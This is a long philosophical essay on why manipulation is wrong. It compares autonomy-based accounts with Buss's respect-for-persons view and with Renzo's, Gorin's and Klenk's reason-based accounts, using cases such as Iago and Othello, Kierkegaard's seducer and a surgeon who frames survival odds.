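Advertising is a useful test of this view because it often influences people without giving them reasons. In a 1987 reply to Arrington, Roger Crisp argued that most of us have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without our knowledge. If an advertisement makes me want a Coke by associating the drink with youth and high spirits, my wanting it conflicts with that second-order desire, even if I approve of wanting a Coke.

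Timothy Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, thinks this argument condemns too much. He adopts John Christman's theory that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed when she considered that process, or would not have resisted if she had considered it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, which is meant to exclude a brainwashed cult member without requiring ordinary consumers to be perfectly rational.

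Aylsworth compares two social media users. Maya's news site shows her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his site that he wants to read a wider range of opinion, but he keeps to a few partisan outlets. He has a strong unconscious wish for sex appeal, which the site uses by showing him advertisements that subtly suggest broad reading is sexy. He starts reading more widely, and sincerely says that he does it because he enjoys the articles.

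Aylsworth reads Crisp's argument as implying that both sites violate their users' autonomy, but he disagrees about Ricardo. Maya would reject her desires if she saw where they came from, whereas Ricardo might not mind and be glad of the help. Aylsworth concludes that manipulating someone's desires can be justifiable if they accept, or would accept, both the end and the means. He thinks most advertising fails this test, since few people would agree to let a company give them new desires to increase its profits. He also says he doesn't mean to justify paternalistic manipulation.

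His most persuasive case is Samantha, who goes to a hypnotist because nothing else has helped her stop smoking. The hypnotist uses one of her unconscious fears, and she quits. It would be strange to say the hypnotist violated her autonomy, since she asked him to do this. Her case shows that bypassing someone's reasoning does not always violate their autonomy.

Ricardo's case is harder because he didn't ask. He told the site what he wanted to read, but not that it could use his sexual vanity to get him to read it. Aylsworth grants that he might object to this on reflection, and that reasonable people would differ. But suppose he wouldn't object. A dentist who pulls a patient's tooth without asking can't excuse herself on the grounds that he would have said yes, even if he would have. The patient can be glad to lose the tooth and still think she should have asked. Similarly, the fact that Ricardo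 would accept the site's influence may show that his new desire is his own, but it doesn't show that the site was entitled to give it to him.

We also need to decide whether to consult the earlier or the later Ricardo. Someone whose tastes have changed, like Greenspan's student who becomes a historian, will often approve of the change. Christman's conditions exclude approval that comes from impaired reflection, but a person may reflect well even though a manipulator has changed what she likes. Asking her earlier self would avoid this problem, but it would make her old preferences the standard, which seems wrong if she has since learned something.

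### Manipulation that increases autonomy

Manipulation sometimes seems wrong even when it increases a person's autonomy, which is a problem for the view that it is wrong because it reduces autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers for her and makes her better at examining her own life. We can suppose that he flatters her about a talent he hasn't noticed. If he had left her alone, she would have had fewer options and been less able to judge them.

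The case of the woman whose friend manipulates her into staying away from an abusive partner is slightly different. The friend may not give her any new capacity, but does help her carry out her own decision, and returning could take away much of her independence. Honest help would have been better in both cases. The teacher could have told the student what the class might do for her.

A defender of the autonomy explanation can consistently deny that the teacher or the friend did anything wrong, even pro tanto, but this gives up the most natural reason for preferring the honest way. The defender might say that the flattery was wrong because it was a lie, but the teacher could also influence the student without lying. Suppose he knows that she can't bear to fall behind her sister, and he mentions, truthfully, that her sister got an A in the class. He still seems to have had a reason to talk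 to her about the class itself. If the defender denies this, the defender has to explain away a judgment that many people share. If the defender finds the reason outside autonomy, then autonomy is not the whole explanation.

The other answer is that such manipulation reduces autonomy now but increases it later. The immediate loss makes it pro tanto wrong, and the later gain explains why it may be justified on balance. The encyclopedia describes this as the more plausible answer, and it gives the verdicts most people want. However, its defender has to show that there is an immediate loss. Suppose the woman's temptation to go back comes from a fear that she would disown on reflection. Then, on an endorsement theory, the temptation isn't fully her own, and it is unclear what autonomy she loses when the friend manipulates her into resisting it. The defender could appeal instead to the woman's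 right to reconsider, but that right concerns who was entitled to decide, not how much autonomy she had.

This answer also treats autonomy as something we can add up. If a small loss now is acceptable for a larger gain later, the teacher may keep steering the student from class to class for years, as long as the student ends up with more autonomy overall. People who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even for the sake of her own greater autonomy will not accept this. The answer also implies that when the immediate loss is tiny, the wrong is tiny too, however calculating the manipulator was.

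### Promoting autonomy and respecting persons

Cave considers a similar objection, that manipulation might improve someone's understanding of herself and so make her harder to manipulate in future. He replies that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect her capacity to manage her own motives, whatever the consequences. This reply handles the case of the student and her teacher more neatly than either of the other answers, at least if we extend it beyond the narrow range of cases Cave has in mind. But it no longer explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy.

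To *promote* autonomy is to treat it as a good and try to increase it. To *respect* an autonomous person is to treat her as her capacity to run her own life requires, whether or not this increases autonomy overall. Usually the two go together, but they conflict if the teacher can stop a colleague from manipulating two students only by manipulating a third. If only the total amount of autonomy matters, and the effects on each student are the same, he should manipulate the third. She can still complain that he owed her honest treatment, and that the benefit to the others doesn't cancel this obligation.

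Manipulation can also be wrong without undermining autonomy when it fails. If the student sees through the flattery and signs up for something else, she has lost no autonomy and may even have become a little shrewder, but she can still resent the attempt.

Both ideas appear in Raz. On Burra's account, Raz values the capacity for autonomy only because exercising it is valuable, and he allows the state to promote people's autonomy by limiting their options. But he also thinks that coercion can insult a person by treating her as if she were not autonomous, even when the options it removes matter very little. Raz says this about coercion, though it would be natural to say it about manipulation too.

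Answering a question from the public about advertising, Brink (2008) observes that many people would care about how we treat others as well as about their welfare, and would say that respecting people includes treating them as capable of making most of their own decisions. The same point applies to autonomy, since a person can end up with more autonomy and still have been treated badly. This leaves open whether we owe people respect because autonomy is valuable or for some other reason. Sarah Buss thinks the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy.

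## Sarah Buss's argument from respect for persons

Buss argues for this claim in two parts in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (*Ethics*, 2005). First, a manipulated person usually still makes her own choice, so she keeps her autonomy. Second, an autonomous person would have no good reason to object to all manipulation, because much of it is harmless and some is worth having.

Clancy Martin and Alan Strudler replied to Buss in detail in *Much Ado About Truth* (2012). They and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy report her case against autonomy much more fully than what she would put in its place. Buss had already discussed respect in *Appearing Respectful* (1999), an article about good manners. That article suggests what she might say about a manipulator, but applying it to manipulation is an inference.

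### Manipulated people still choose

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss's opening point is that manipulation doesn't take away its target's choice, and typically presupposes that she will make one. Someone who manipulates a woman into signing a contract or falling in love needs her to decide to do it. Iago needs Othello to consider the evidence, draw a conclusion and act on it without being forced.

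Martin and Strudler reconstruct the argument as one about deception, which is their main interest:

1. Someone acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she thinks her circumstances justify.
2. A person can make the choice that she thinks her circumstances justify even if someone has deceived her.
3. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and its wrongness must come from something else.

They think the first premise has some appeal, and illustrate it with Columbus. He believed, on the best evidence he had, that he might reach India by sailing west. He was wrong, but the decision to sail was as much his own as any decision could be. If a false belief doesn't undermine autonomy in his case, it is not obvious why it should do so whenever another person causes it. Othello also gives the premise some support. He kills Desdemona because he thinks she has betrayed him and that this justifies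 killing her. Audiences hold him responsible for her death, which they wouldn't if he had killed her while sleepwalking.

Buss argues against Kantians who say deception is wrong because of its effect on autonomy. One of them, Barbara Herman, wrote that deception makes a person act on desires that are not hers "all the way down". Buss takes this to mean that a desire is fully a person's own only if nothing outside her caused it. She shows that this can't be right, because anyone who falls in love does so partly because of the person she falls in love with, so no act of love would be autonomous. Martin and Strudler agree that the view is hopeless but doubt that Herman held it. They think a desire can have outside causes and still be the person's own, as long as acting on it expresses what she most deeply wants from the thing she is choosing.

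Buss's argument works better for deception than for temptation. Martin and Strudler point out that a seducer can exploit someone's weaknesses without deceiving him, by arousing desires he finds hard to control. They compare this to offering a drink to a struggling alcoholic. The alcoholic may take the drink while thinking that he shouldn't, and then he is not making the choice he thinks his circumstances justify. The same is true of Pat in Cave's example, who gives in to Sam's charm despite resolving to abstain. The first premise gives no reason to call either choice autonomous.

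Buss could answer that the alcoholic and Pat still choose, even if against their own judgment. But if making any choice is enough for autonomy, then coercion doesn't undermine it either, since a mugger's victim chooses to hand over his wallet. Few people would accept that. So Buss seems to need something like the first premise, and with that premise her argument covers Iago but not every manipulator.

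### Deep mistakes and misplaced trust

Martin and Strudler also deny that Buss's first premise is true of deception. In one of their examples, a neuroscientist who hates dogs secretly gives her husband desires that make him glad to give up his schnauzer. He takes the dog to the pound, and since his new desires fit well with his old ones, he thinks he is doing the right thing. They say he ought to feel confused if he finds out what she did, because it is no longer clear which choice would really be his.

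Martin and Strudler's other example concerns beliefs. Scientists abduct a man, put his brain in a vat and supply it with experiences of ordinary life. Each morning he thinks he is choosing to eat pancakes. Martin and Strudler consider this a bigger problem for Buss's argument than the case of the dog. The husband could find out the truth and still decide to give up the schnauzer, but the man in the vat couldn't make his choice again once he knew that there were no pancakes and that he couldn't eat.

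In a variation on this story, the man falls into the vat by accident instead of being kidnapped. His choice of breakfast still seems less autonomous than he would like. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a person's mistake about the facts behind a choice, the less autonomous the choice is. They make exceptions for reasonable gambles, such as the one Columbus took, and for mistakes that are the person's own fault. If Columbus had ignored the evidence and sailed on an astrologer's advice, his choice would have been foolish but still autonomous.

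Martin and Strudler apply this principle to a story that Buss also uses, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer* (1843). Johannes makes a young woman, Cordelia, fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and his plans for their future. He wants her to give herself to him freely, and he even leads her to break off their engagement believing it is her own idea. Then he abandons her. Martin and Strudler argue that Cordelia is deeply mistaken about him through no fault of her own. She isn't taking a reasonable gamble either, because she thinks they both want love when he only wants a night with her. They conclude that Johannes violates her autonomy, even though she does what she thinks is right.

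This is a good reply to the first premise, since autonomy that could survive life in a vat would hardly be worth protecting. But it gives less support to the view that manipulation is wrong *because* it undermines autonomy. Nobody has wronged the man who falls into the vat, though he loses as much autonomy as the man the scientists kidnap.

The exception for mistakes that are a person's own fault is also awkward. Othello asks for proof he can see with his own eyes, then settles for a story about a handkerchief. To the extent that his mistake is his own fault, Martin and Strudler's principle implies that Iago damaged his autonomy less than he would have damaged a more careful man's. But manipulators look for careless, jealous or vain people, and manipulating them is no less wrong than manipulating anyone else.

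Martin and Strudler also make an argument about trust. Cordelia comes to trust Johannes gradually, as any sensible person would. Once she accepts what he tells her without checking it, he controls part of her decision, and he betrays her by using that power to deceive her. This explains why Johannes is to blame, which the vat example could not do. The argument also fits Iago, whom Othello calls honest. It doesn't fit the waitress in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, who has no reason to trust the pickup artist and may not trust him at all, or the father's guilt trip, which his daughter sees through.

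Even a breach of trust can be innocent, as another of Martin and Strudler's examples shows. A soldier coming home from Iraq asks a friend to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend makes up a story about needing help there, which the husband believes, and he is delighted to find his wife waiting. Someone he trusted misled him, through no fault of his own, but he has nothing to complain about.

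Martin and Strudler explain this by saying that the friend doesn't violate the husband's autonomy. On their view, a deceiver doesn't violate someone's autonomy if he reasonably thinks he is acting for that person's sake, isn't trying to correct a defect in them, and is trying to secure a good that they will share in and that only deception can provide, such as a happy surprise.

It is hard to see this as a principle about autonomy. The husband would have been no more mistaken if the friend had been luring him out of the house to burgle it. The two cases differ in why the friend deceives him, and Martin and Strudler themselves say that the friend acts "out of respect for him". Buss could agree, and add that respect distinguishes the friend from Johannes. Martin and Strudler might answer that violating someone's autonomy *means* failing to respect her as an autonomous person, but then much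 of their disagreement with Buss is about words.

### Would an autonomous person object?

Buss also denies that manipulation is wrong because an autonomous person, thinking rationally, would refuse to let anyone manipulate her. Someone could make this argument while accepting that manipulated people choose for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of manipulation and deception as "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require it.

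Martin and Strudler agree with Buss here. They say that a suitor who falls to his knees and tells the whole truth about himself will go home alone. They note that even Kant, in his lectures on ethics, thought it natural for people forming a friendship to hide their weaknesses to avoid making a bad impression.

Martin and Strudler take their own example from Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*. Beatrice and Benedick insult each other and announce that they have no use for love. They have been involved before, it ended badly, and neither will risk being the first to admit an interest. So Benedick's friends trick him by letting him overhear them say that Beatrice is desperately in love with him, and Beatrice's friends do the same to her. Each becomes willing to love the other, and at the end of the play they marry. If either had honestly declared an interest at the start, it would probably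 have scared the other off. Martin and Strudler think that nobody wrongs Beatrice or Benedick, and that the deceptions help them to trust each other.

Buss needs only one case of manipulation that an autonomous person could reasonably welcome to refute the claim that such a person would refuse *all* manipulation. Beatrice's case can therefore serve as a counterexample even if it works only because Shakespeare arranged a happy ending. If Benedick had really been indifferent, the trick would have humiliated Beatrice, and she would have been right to be angry.

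The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that manipulation is not wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it. On this view, such a person would accept what Beatrice's friends do and refuse what Johannes does, so only Johannes acts wrongly.

This gives the right verdicts, but we still need to know *why* she would refuse one and accept the other. If she would refuse because Johannes treats her without respect, then the disrespect explains the wrong, and her refusal is only a sign of it. If she would refuse because of what he does to her autonomy, the defender has to show that Cordelia loses something that Beatrice keeps, even though both women fall in love partly because of lies.

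The defender could use the wider definition of autonomy, which includes the power to achieve one's chosen ends. False beliefs and pressure can both reduce that power. Cordelia wants a man who loves her, and Johannes's lies lead her to one who doesn't, whereas the friends' lies lead Beatrice to one who does. But this makes the wrong depend on how things turn out. Suppose Johannes had unexpectedly fallen in love with Cordelia and married her. She would have achieved her end, but if she later read his diary, she could still complain about how he had treated her.

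Another response to Buss is that innocent courtship isn't manipulation. *Seduction* (2007), a short blog post, raises the concern that a seducer treats someone as a mere means if he tempts her to act against her better judgment. One reader replied that a suitor can use flowers and serenades to show a side of himself that is normally hard to see. The blogger agreed and said that the objection disappears if the suitor is trying to communicate rather than manipulate.

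That is true of a lot of courtship. A man who takes trouble over a present is giving evidence that he cares. But a man might also wait three days to reply to a message because he wants to seem less keen than he is. He is trying to give a false impression because he thinks it will work. If this is manipulation, it is so mild that hardly anyone would call it wrong, and Buss's argument needs only examples like this.

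Philosophers who write about seduction also disagree about how much of it is innocent. In *Ethical Seduction*, Tillman argues that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself. He thinks it appeals to people partly because it engages their latent desires indirectly and without reasoning, so a suitor who only gave reasons would leave out something people want. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Cave appeals to autonomy to argue that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even if it involves no force or fraud and doesn't take advantage of anyone's desperation. These claims are compatible, since Cave condemns only some seduction, and Buss's view of respect might provide a way to tell which seduction is wrong.

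### What respect requires

In her article on manners, Buss starts from the idea that all people have dignity, a value that doesn't depend on their rank or on anything they have done. They have it simply as persons, who can judge their own situations and choose their goals accordingly. Treating people with respect means treating them in a way that acknowledges this value.

Buss's view differs from the autonomy view in what we are supposed to value, although the capacity that gives a person dignity is close to what many writers call autonomy. In a footnote, Buss disagrees with Raz's claim that people's rights are based on their interests. She holds that a person's interests matter morally because the person herself does. If we extend this to autonomy, other people should care about a woman's interest in running her own life because they should respect her, not the other way round. They could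 then fail to respect her without reducing her autonomy.

Buss says most philosophers agree that we acknowledge other people's value by letting them constrain our decisions. We take account of their ends and adjust our plans to fit. Philosophers disagree about how much adjustment this takes, but many assume that respect requires nothing else. Buss argues that it requires more, because a rude person may leave everyone free to pursue their goals and still treat them disrespectfully. She finds some support in Kant, who condemned mocking a person's faults to deprive him of the respect he deserves, which need not interfere with anything he is trying to do.

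The teacher who flatters a student into taking a class that is good for her doesn't obstruct any of her goals, and he may help her reach some of them. If respect required only that he accommodate her ends, she would have nothing to complain about, but on Buss's broader view she might. Buss's argument about rudeness doesn't show that he was disrespectful, because flattery is usually polite. But it counters the claim that he can't have been, given how well things went for the student.

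Buss's interest in manners also makes it less surprising that she tolerates some deception. She quotes Hume's remark that well-bred people affect deference to one another and disguise their contempt. She also discusses a passage where Hume says that a Spaniard leaves his house before his guest to show that the guest is master of it, while in other countries the host goes out last as a mark of deference. Buss thinks the guest enjoys such gestures because he understands that they are a way of showing that he matters. If that is right, a host who hides his boredom may be respecting his guest even though he gives him a false impression. A suitor who tries to be charming may be doing something similar, as long as his effort shows that he cares what the woman thinks of him.

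Buss quotes Kant to explain why respect is a constraint on what we may do, and not just one more consideration to weigh. Kant describes dignity as a worth that has no price and can't be exchanged for any equivalent. If the student has that kind of worth, the teacher can't make up for treating her with disrespect by benefiting her later.

This doesn't make manipulation absolutely wrong if, as Buss thinks, manipulation is often benign. Respect rules out disrespect, and some manipulation isn't disrespectful. Manipulation would then be prima facie wrong. In an innocent courtship the presumption against it fails, so there is no wrong for the benefits to outweigh. Even if an interrogator treats a prisoner with disrespect by manipulating her to save a city, one can hold that a constraint gives way to prevent a catastrophe without holding that it gives way whenever breaking it would do more good.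 Kant's remark about price does not settle whether the constraint gives way in such a case.

### In what sense a tool?

If Buss is right that manipulated people choose for themselves, then a manipulator doesn't use his target in quite the way one uses a hammer. Iago's plan depends on Othello's ability to draw conclusions and act on them. The objection must therefore be that Iago uses Othello's ability to choose, not that he prevents Othello from choosing.

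Buss's account of respect best supports the purpose reading of the tool charge. She says we acknowledge people's value partly by letting their ends limit what we do. Johannes does not let Cordelia's ends limit what he does. He gets her to serve his own ends and considers hers only to find out what will work.

The method reading also has some support. If a person has dignity because she can evaluate her situation for herself, someone who deliberately gives her false evidence shows little regard for that ability. But Buss can't accept the strict version of this reading, because it would condemn the suitor for wondering when to pay a compliment, and she thinks his behaviour may be perfectly benign.

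Buss's remark that persons set their own goals doesn't establish the goal-control reading, on which Johannes sets Cordelia's goal for her. She makes the remark to explain what gives a person dignity, and she doesn't go on to say that anyone who influences a person's goals has taken control of them. Her argument against the autonomy view also counts against this reading, because that argument depends on the claim that people like Cordelia make their own choices.

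### Suitors and villains

Iago acts wrongly on any theory of respect, but the theory should also explain what his manipulation adds to his malice. If he had tried to ruin Othello as an open enemy, he would have shown just as little concern for Othello's ends. Buss's discussion of manners suggests an answer. People use courtesy and friendliness to show each other that they matter. Iago fakes these signs of regard so that Othello will listen to him, which an open enemy doesn't do. A host who hides his boredom also pretends, but he does it for his guest's sake.

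The suitor differs from Iago and Johannes if he lets the woman's ends limit what he does to win her. Suppose she is seeing him to find out whether they could be happy together. He can plan what to wear and hide his nervousness without interfering with that purpose, but he defeats it if he hides that he is already married. Johannes might pay the same compliments as an honest suitor, but he would not give up a tactic if he found it was bad for Cordelia. This seems a better way to tell them apart than their techniques, which may be identical.

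Martin and Strudler give more weight to the deceived person's own role. Beatrice and Benedick are both happy to believe what their friends want them to believe, and each wants to seduce the other as well as to fall in love. They see each other as equals, and would have lost interest if either had felt that the other was taking control. This helps explain why the play is funny and Kierkegaard's story isn't. But a person's wish to believe something doesn't make it acceptable to deceive them. Martin and Strudler admit that Cordelia deceives herself a little too, since everything she hopes about Johannes seems to turn out to be true. They don't blame her, because she is young and he works on her constantly.

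It can be hard to let someone's ends limit what one does without knowing what those ends are. *Seduction* raises this problem and points out that asking isn't always a solution, because asking people whether they would like a surprise party spoils the surprise. The post suggests that a person who recognises that the other's ends matter probably can't go too far wrong. That seems optimistic, because people in love are good at persuading themselves that the other person secretly feels the same. It helps to require, as Martin and Strudler do, that the suitor be *reasonable* in thinking that he acts for the other person's sake. They say that if Johannes claimed to be doing Cordelia good, he would be deluding himself.

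Another problem is that people's ends can conflict. Sam may sincerely want Pat to be happy, and may even be right that they belong together. But Pat has also decided to take a month to think, and Sam disregards that decision. If we say that Sam should have respected it, we are appealing to the idea that Pat should have the chance to think without interference, as well as to what Pat wants out of life. Buss can agree, because she holds that people have dignity because they can evaluate their own situations. But this brings her closer to the people she criticises. The remaining difference is that, on her view, Sam could wrong Pat by trying to break the resolution even if he failed and Pat's autonomy suffered no damage.

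The surgeon who quotes the survival rate to get a patient to agree to an operation is a harder case for this account than any seducer. She isn't selfish, she is polite, and she wants the patient to live, as he does. She has accommodated his ends about as well as anyone could, and if that were all he could ask for, he would have no complaint about how she handled him. Buss says that respect takes more than this, but the addition she argues for is courtesy, and the surgeon may be very courteous. To explain the patient's complaint, we would need to know what the surgeon owes him while he is deciding.

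## Manipulation as misuse of a person's capacity to respond to reasons

A patient deciding whether to have an operation is trying to work out what he has reason to do. Besides courtesy and concern for his welfare, perhaps the surgeon owes it to him not to interfere with that effort. Several philosophers have developed this idea, but they disagree about whether a manipulator wants the target to respond badly to her reasons or doesn't care how she responds to them as long as she does what he wants.

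### Turning a person's reasoning against itself

Massimo Renzo, a philosopher at King's College London, defends a version of the first view in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulating people means intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to their reasons for action, to make them fall short. A reason for action is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. For example, the danger of a disease is a reason to treat it.

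People can fail to respond properly to reasons in two ways. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support anti-discrimination policies at his office. A colleague could play on his insecurity to get him to oppose the policies, although he has good reason to support them. Or the colleague could persuade him that supporting them will impress the boss. If he supported them only for that reason, he would be doing what he has reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

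A manipulator usually works indirectly, through the target's beliefs and feelings. People act on these, and they can have good or bad reasons for them, just as they can for actions. He can therefore give her misleading evidence, or stir up a feeling that the facts don't justify, so that she acts on it. Drugging her or hitting her on the head could also stop her from acting on her reasons, but nobody would call that manipulation, because it stops her from deliberating and a manipulator needs her to deliberate.

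In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin borrows an example from Carol Rovane in which manipulation works through a person's reasoning. You are leaving the house without your umbrella, and someone thinks it would be amusing to make you take it. She knows that you always take yours when your housemates have taken theirs, so she removes every umbrella but yours from the stand by the door. You notice, conclude that the others have taken their umbrellas, and pick up your own. She hasn't said a word to you, and the trick would fail if you were too absent-minded to draw the conclusion.

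Iago relies on Othello's reasoning in the same way. Because Othello demands proof, Iago can count on him to act if he thinks he has it. Iago then corrupts the evidence by leaving Desdemona's handkerchief in the rooms of Cassio, a young officer, and hinting at an affair while pretending he would rather not speak. Othello infers that she gave Cassio the handkerchief. He becomes jealous, as many people would if that were true, and decides to kill her. His own reasoning has led him to do something he has every reason not to do, and to ruin himself as Iago wanted.

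Renzo says that a manipulator takes over the target's practical agency, her capacity to decide and act for reasons, and turns it against itself. He calls this "a special form of using someone as a means" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is special because the manipulator uses the target's agency. A man who shelters from the wind behind a stranger uses her body, but Iago uses Othello's ability to judge and decide, which is close to what Kant meant by the "humanity" that we must never treat merely as a means.

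A baker who sells good bread at a fair price also counts on his customers to think about what they need and then give him their money. But his plan works if they respond correctly to their reasons, while Iago's works only if Othello doesn't. Renzo's charge is therefore that the manipulator both interferes with the target's reasoning and uses the result for his own purposes. The first part belongs to the method reading of the tool charge and the second to the purpose reading. Together they explain how Iago can use Othello as a tool by using a decision that Othello makes himself.

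They also suggest how manipulation differs from coercion. Like a manipulator, a mugger uses his victim's agency for his own ends, but she may be reasoning well when she hands over her wallet, because he has given her a strong reason to do it.

Renzo accepts Buss's claim that manipulated people can act autonomously. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb and kill many innocent people. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. Renzo compares this with two other versions, one in which an optical illusion misleads her and one in which Al believes what he tells her. Bianca reasons the same way in all three, and Renzo grants that she is equally autonomous and responsible in each.

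Renzo still thinks the manipulation affects who is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning who would have no complaint if someone harmed them to protect Clint. When Al has manipulated Bianca, his liability pre-empts hers to some degree, and sometimes completely. If that is right, what Al did to Bianca matters morally even though it didn't reduce her autonomy. However, Al is also trying to get an innocent man killed, and that might be enough to explain why he should bear the harm involved in stopping it. The example would be better evidence for Renzo's view of manipulation if Al's purpose were harmless.

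### Imposing an end on someone

A man might keep his friend from going back to her abusive partner by making her afraid that everyone will despise her if she does. He isn't trying to make her serve a project of his own, so it is less obvious that he treats her as a means.

Renzo answers that a paternalistic manipulator does have his own end, that the target reach her goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying, "I am still imposing my end on you." He accepts that the manipulator cares about the target's happiness, but says the manipulator doesn't treat her as a rational agent who is free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. The woman also falls short in the second of Renzo's two ways. She has good reason to stay away, but she stays away because she fears what people will think.

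This answer seems at first to prove too much. Suppose another friend wants her to stay away just as much. He offers her his spare room, reminds her why she left, and collects her things so that she doesn't have to see her partner. He is also acting on the end that she reach her goal. If that were enough to impose the end on her, most kindness would be an imposition.

Renzo can avoid this result by appealing to his point about her freedom to choose. The second friend leaves the decision to her, and she can turn down the room or tell him that he has misunderstood why she left. The first friend tries to settle the decision by frightening her. So the imposition consists in how the first friend pursues his end, and his having one adds little. That is a reasonable position, but it makes Renzo's view of paternalistic manipulation depend mostly on the method reading. The manipulator's end still matters,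 because it explains why we say that he *uses* her. Someone who carelessly gives her bad information also damages her reasoning, but doesn't use it for anything.

People can also impose on each other without manipulating. A third friend might keep giving the woman sound arguments after she has asked him to stop. And some paternalistic manipulation hardly seems to be an imposition. If she had told the first friend in advance to say whatever it took to keep her from going back, he would be carrying out her instructions. Renzo could reply that she is still free to change her mind and that the friend is preventing her from doing so. But it seems more plausible that her request removes most of her complaint, as a smoker's request to a hypnotist does.

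The surgeon's patient has made no such request. Some defenders of nudges say that she doesn't manipulate him by quoting the survival rate, because she has to present the odds somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, and credits Renzo with a similar argument. The man can't avoid bumping into people, but it doesn't follow that he may deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the surgeon can't avoid influencing her patient a little, but she can avoid choosing her words in order to influence him. She could give him both figures. One would have to come first, but she needn't pick the order most likely to get him to agree.

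### Influence that doesn't track reasons

Gorin thinks manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to *track* reasons, and that a manipulator doesn't have to make the target respond badly to her reasons. On one understanding, an influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the room got colder.

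In one of Gorin's examples, Carlos has had a bad performance review. At the office party he tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He thinks it was, and she has already heard the same from many other people. But he would have said it even if he had thought her work was incompetent, because all he wants is for her to like him. The compliment is true and Lucinda deserves it, but Carlos doesn't give it for either of those reasons.

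Gorin supports his account partly by ruling out others. He argues that manipulation often involves deception, harm, a loss of autonomy, or influence that bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, but doesn't have to involve any of them. If he is right, a theory that explains the wrongness of manipulation by only one of these features will leave some manipulation out.

Deception is the hardest of the four to rule out, because people can deceive each other in many ways. David wants to date Susan and knows that his friend Jack, who prefers to date fellow Catholics, is interested too. David has seen Susan go into a synagogue to discuss a charity event with the rabbi. He truthfully tells Jack that he saw her there, but not why she went, so that Jack will think she is Jewish and lose interest. Carlos deceives Lucinda even more subtly, since he misleads her only about why he is talking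 to her. Gorin suggests that we generally expect people to follow a "Transparency Norm", which forbids them to hide their intentions from us when those intentions bear on our own intentions or interests. David and Carlos both take advantage of this expectation.

But in another of Gorin's cases, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Adams openly tries to get Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, to drink. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of getting drunk. After a very stressful event, she has a drink, then more drinks, and starts to miss work. Adams gets the job. It seems right to say that he manipulated her without deceiving her, even if one could also call this sabotage, because he worked on her desires and needed her to take the drink herself.

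Gorin's earlier example of a man who gives someone good advice for two months, to prepare her for a lie that he never tells, is a possible counterexample to the other three accounts. The advice doesn't harm her. It appeals to her reason and helps her make better-informed decisions, so her autonomy doesn't seem to have suffered. However, someone might deny that he has manipulated her yet, just as a man who buys a crowbar for a burglary and then loses his nerve hasn't burgled anyone. The case of Carlos avoids this objection, because he has no further plan once he has complimented Lucinda. The compliment doesn't seem to harm her or interfere with her ability to run her own life either.

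The tracking test may count too much as manipulation. A barrister argues for whoever hires her, so her efforts to persuade the jury don't depend on which side has the better case. Yet few people think she manipulates jurors by doing her job. One explanation is that jurors know she is paid to argue for one side, and they will hear from the other side as well. Lucinda, by contrast, relies on Carlos to mean his compliments, much as people rely on an adviser to mean his advice. But Wilson isn't relying on Adams for anything, so reliance can't be the whole explanation.

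### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and not enough to what they fail to do. In his view, manipulation is a kind of negligence in which the manipulator chooses his method because it works rather than because it might reveal reasons to the target.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this to the difference between lying and bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar tries to get people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Renzo's manipulator is more like the liar, and Klenk's is more like the bullshitter.

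Klenk says that Iago plans his scheme cleverly and deliberately but is utterly negligent about Othello's reasons, which matter to him only as a way of making Othello behave as he wants. Klenk also imagines that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it.

The description only partly fits Iago. In Shakespeare's version, Iago can't be indifferent to whether Othello sees the reasons he has, because the most important one is that Desdemona is innocent, and Iago's plan fails if Othello sees that. Klenk can correctly reply that someone who hides a person's reasons from him hasn't chosen his method to reveal them, but Renzo's account better describes what makes Iago so much worse than Carlos.

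Klenk's account does better with well-meaning manipulators. He describes a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat better and doesn't care whether they do it for good or bad reasons. Klenk presents this case as a problem for Noggle's trickery view, but it is also a problem for Renzo, who says that manipulators interfere *in order to* make people fall short. The surgeon would be delighted if her patient agreed to the operation after carefully considering the evidence, so she isn't trying to make him decide badly.

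A defender of Renzo could answer that a person intends the means to her end as well as the end. A burglar who breaks a window to get into a house intends to break it, even if he would rather have found it open. The surgeon plans for the patient to be moved by the difference between "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die", which is no reason to have an operation. She therefore intends him to respond to something that isn't a reason, even if she regrets having to do it. This reply works less well for the cafeteria manager, because pupils who take the nearest dish may not be trying to respond to reasons.

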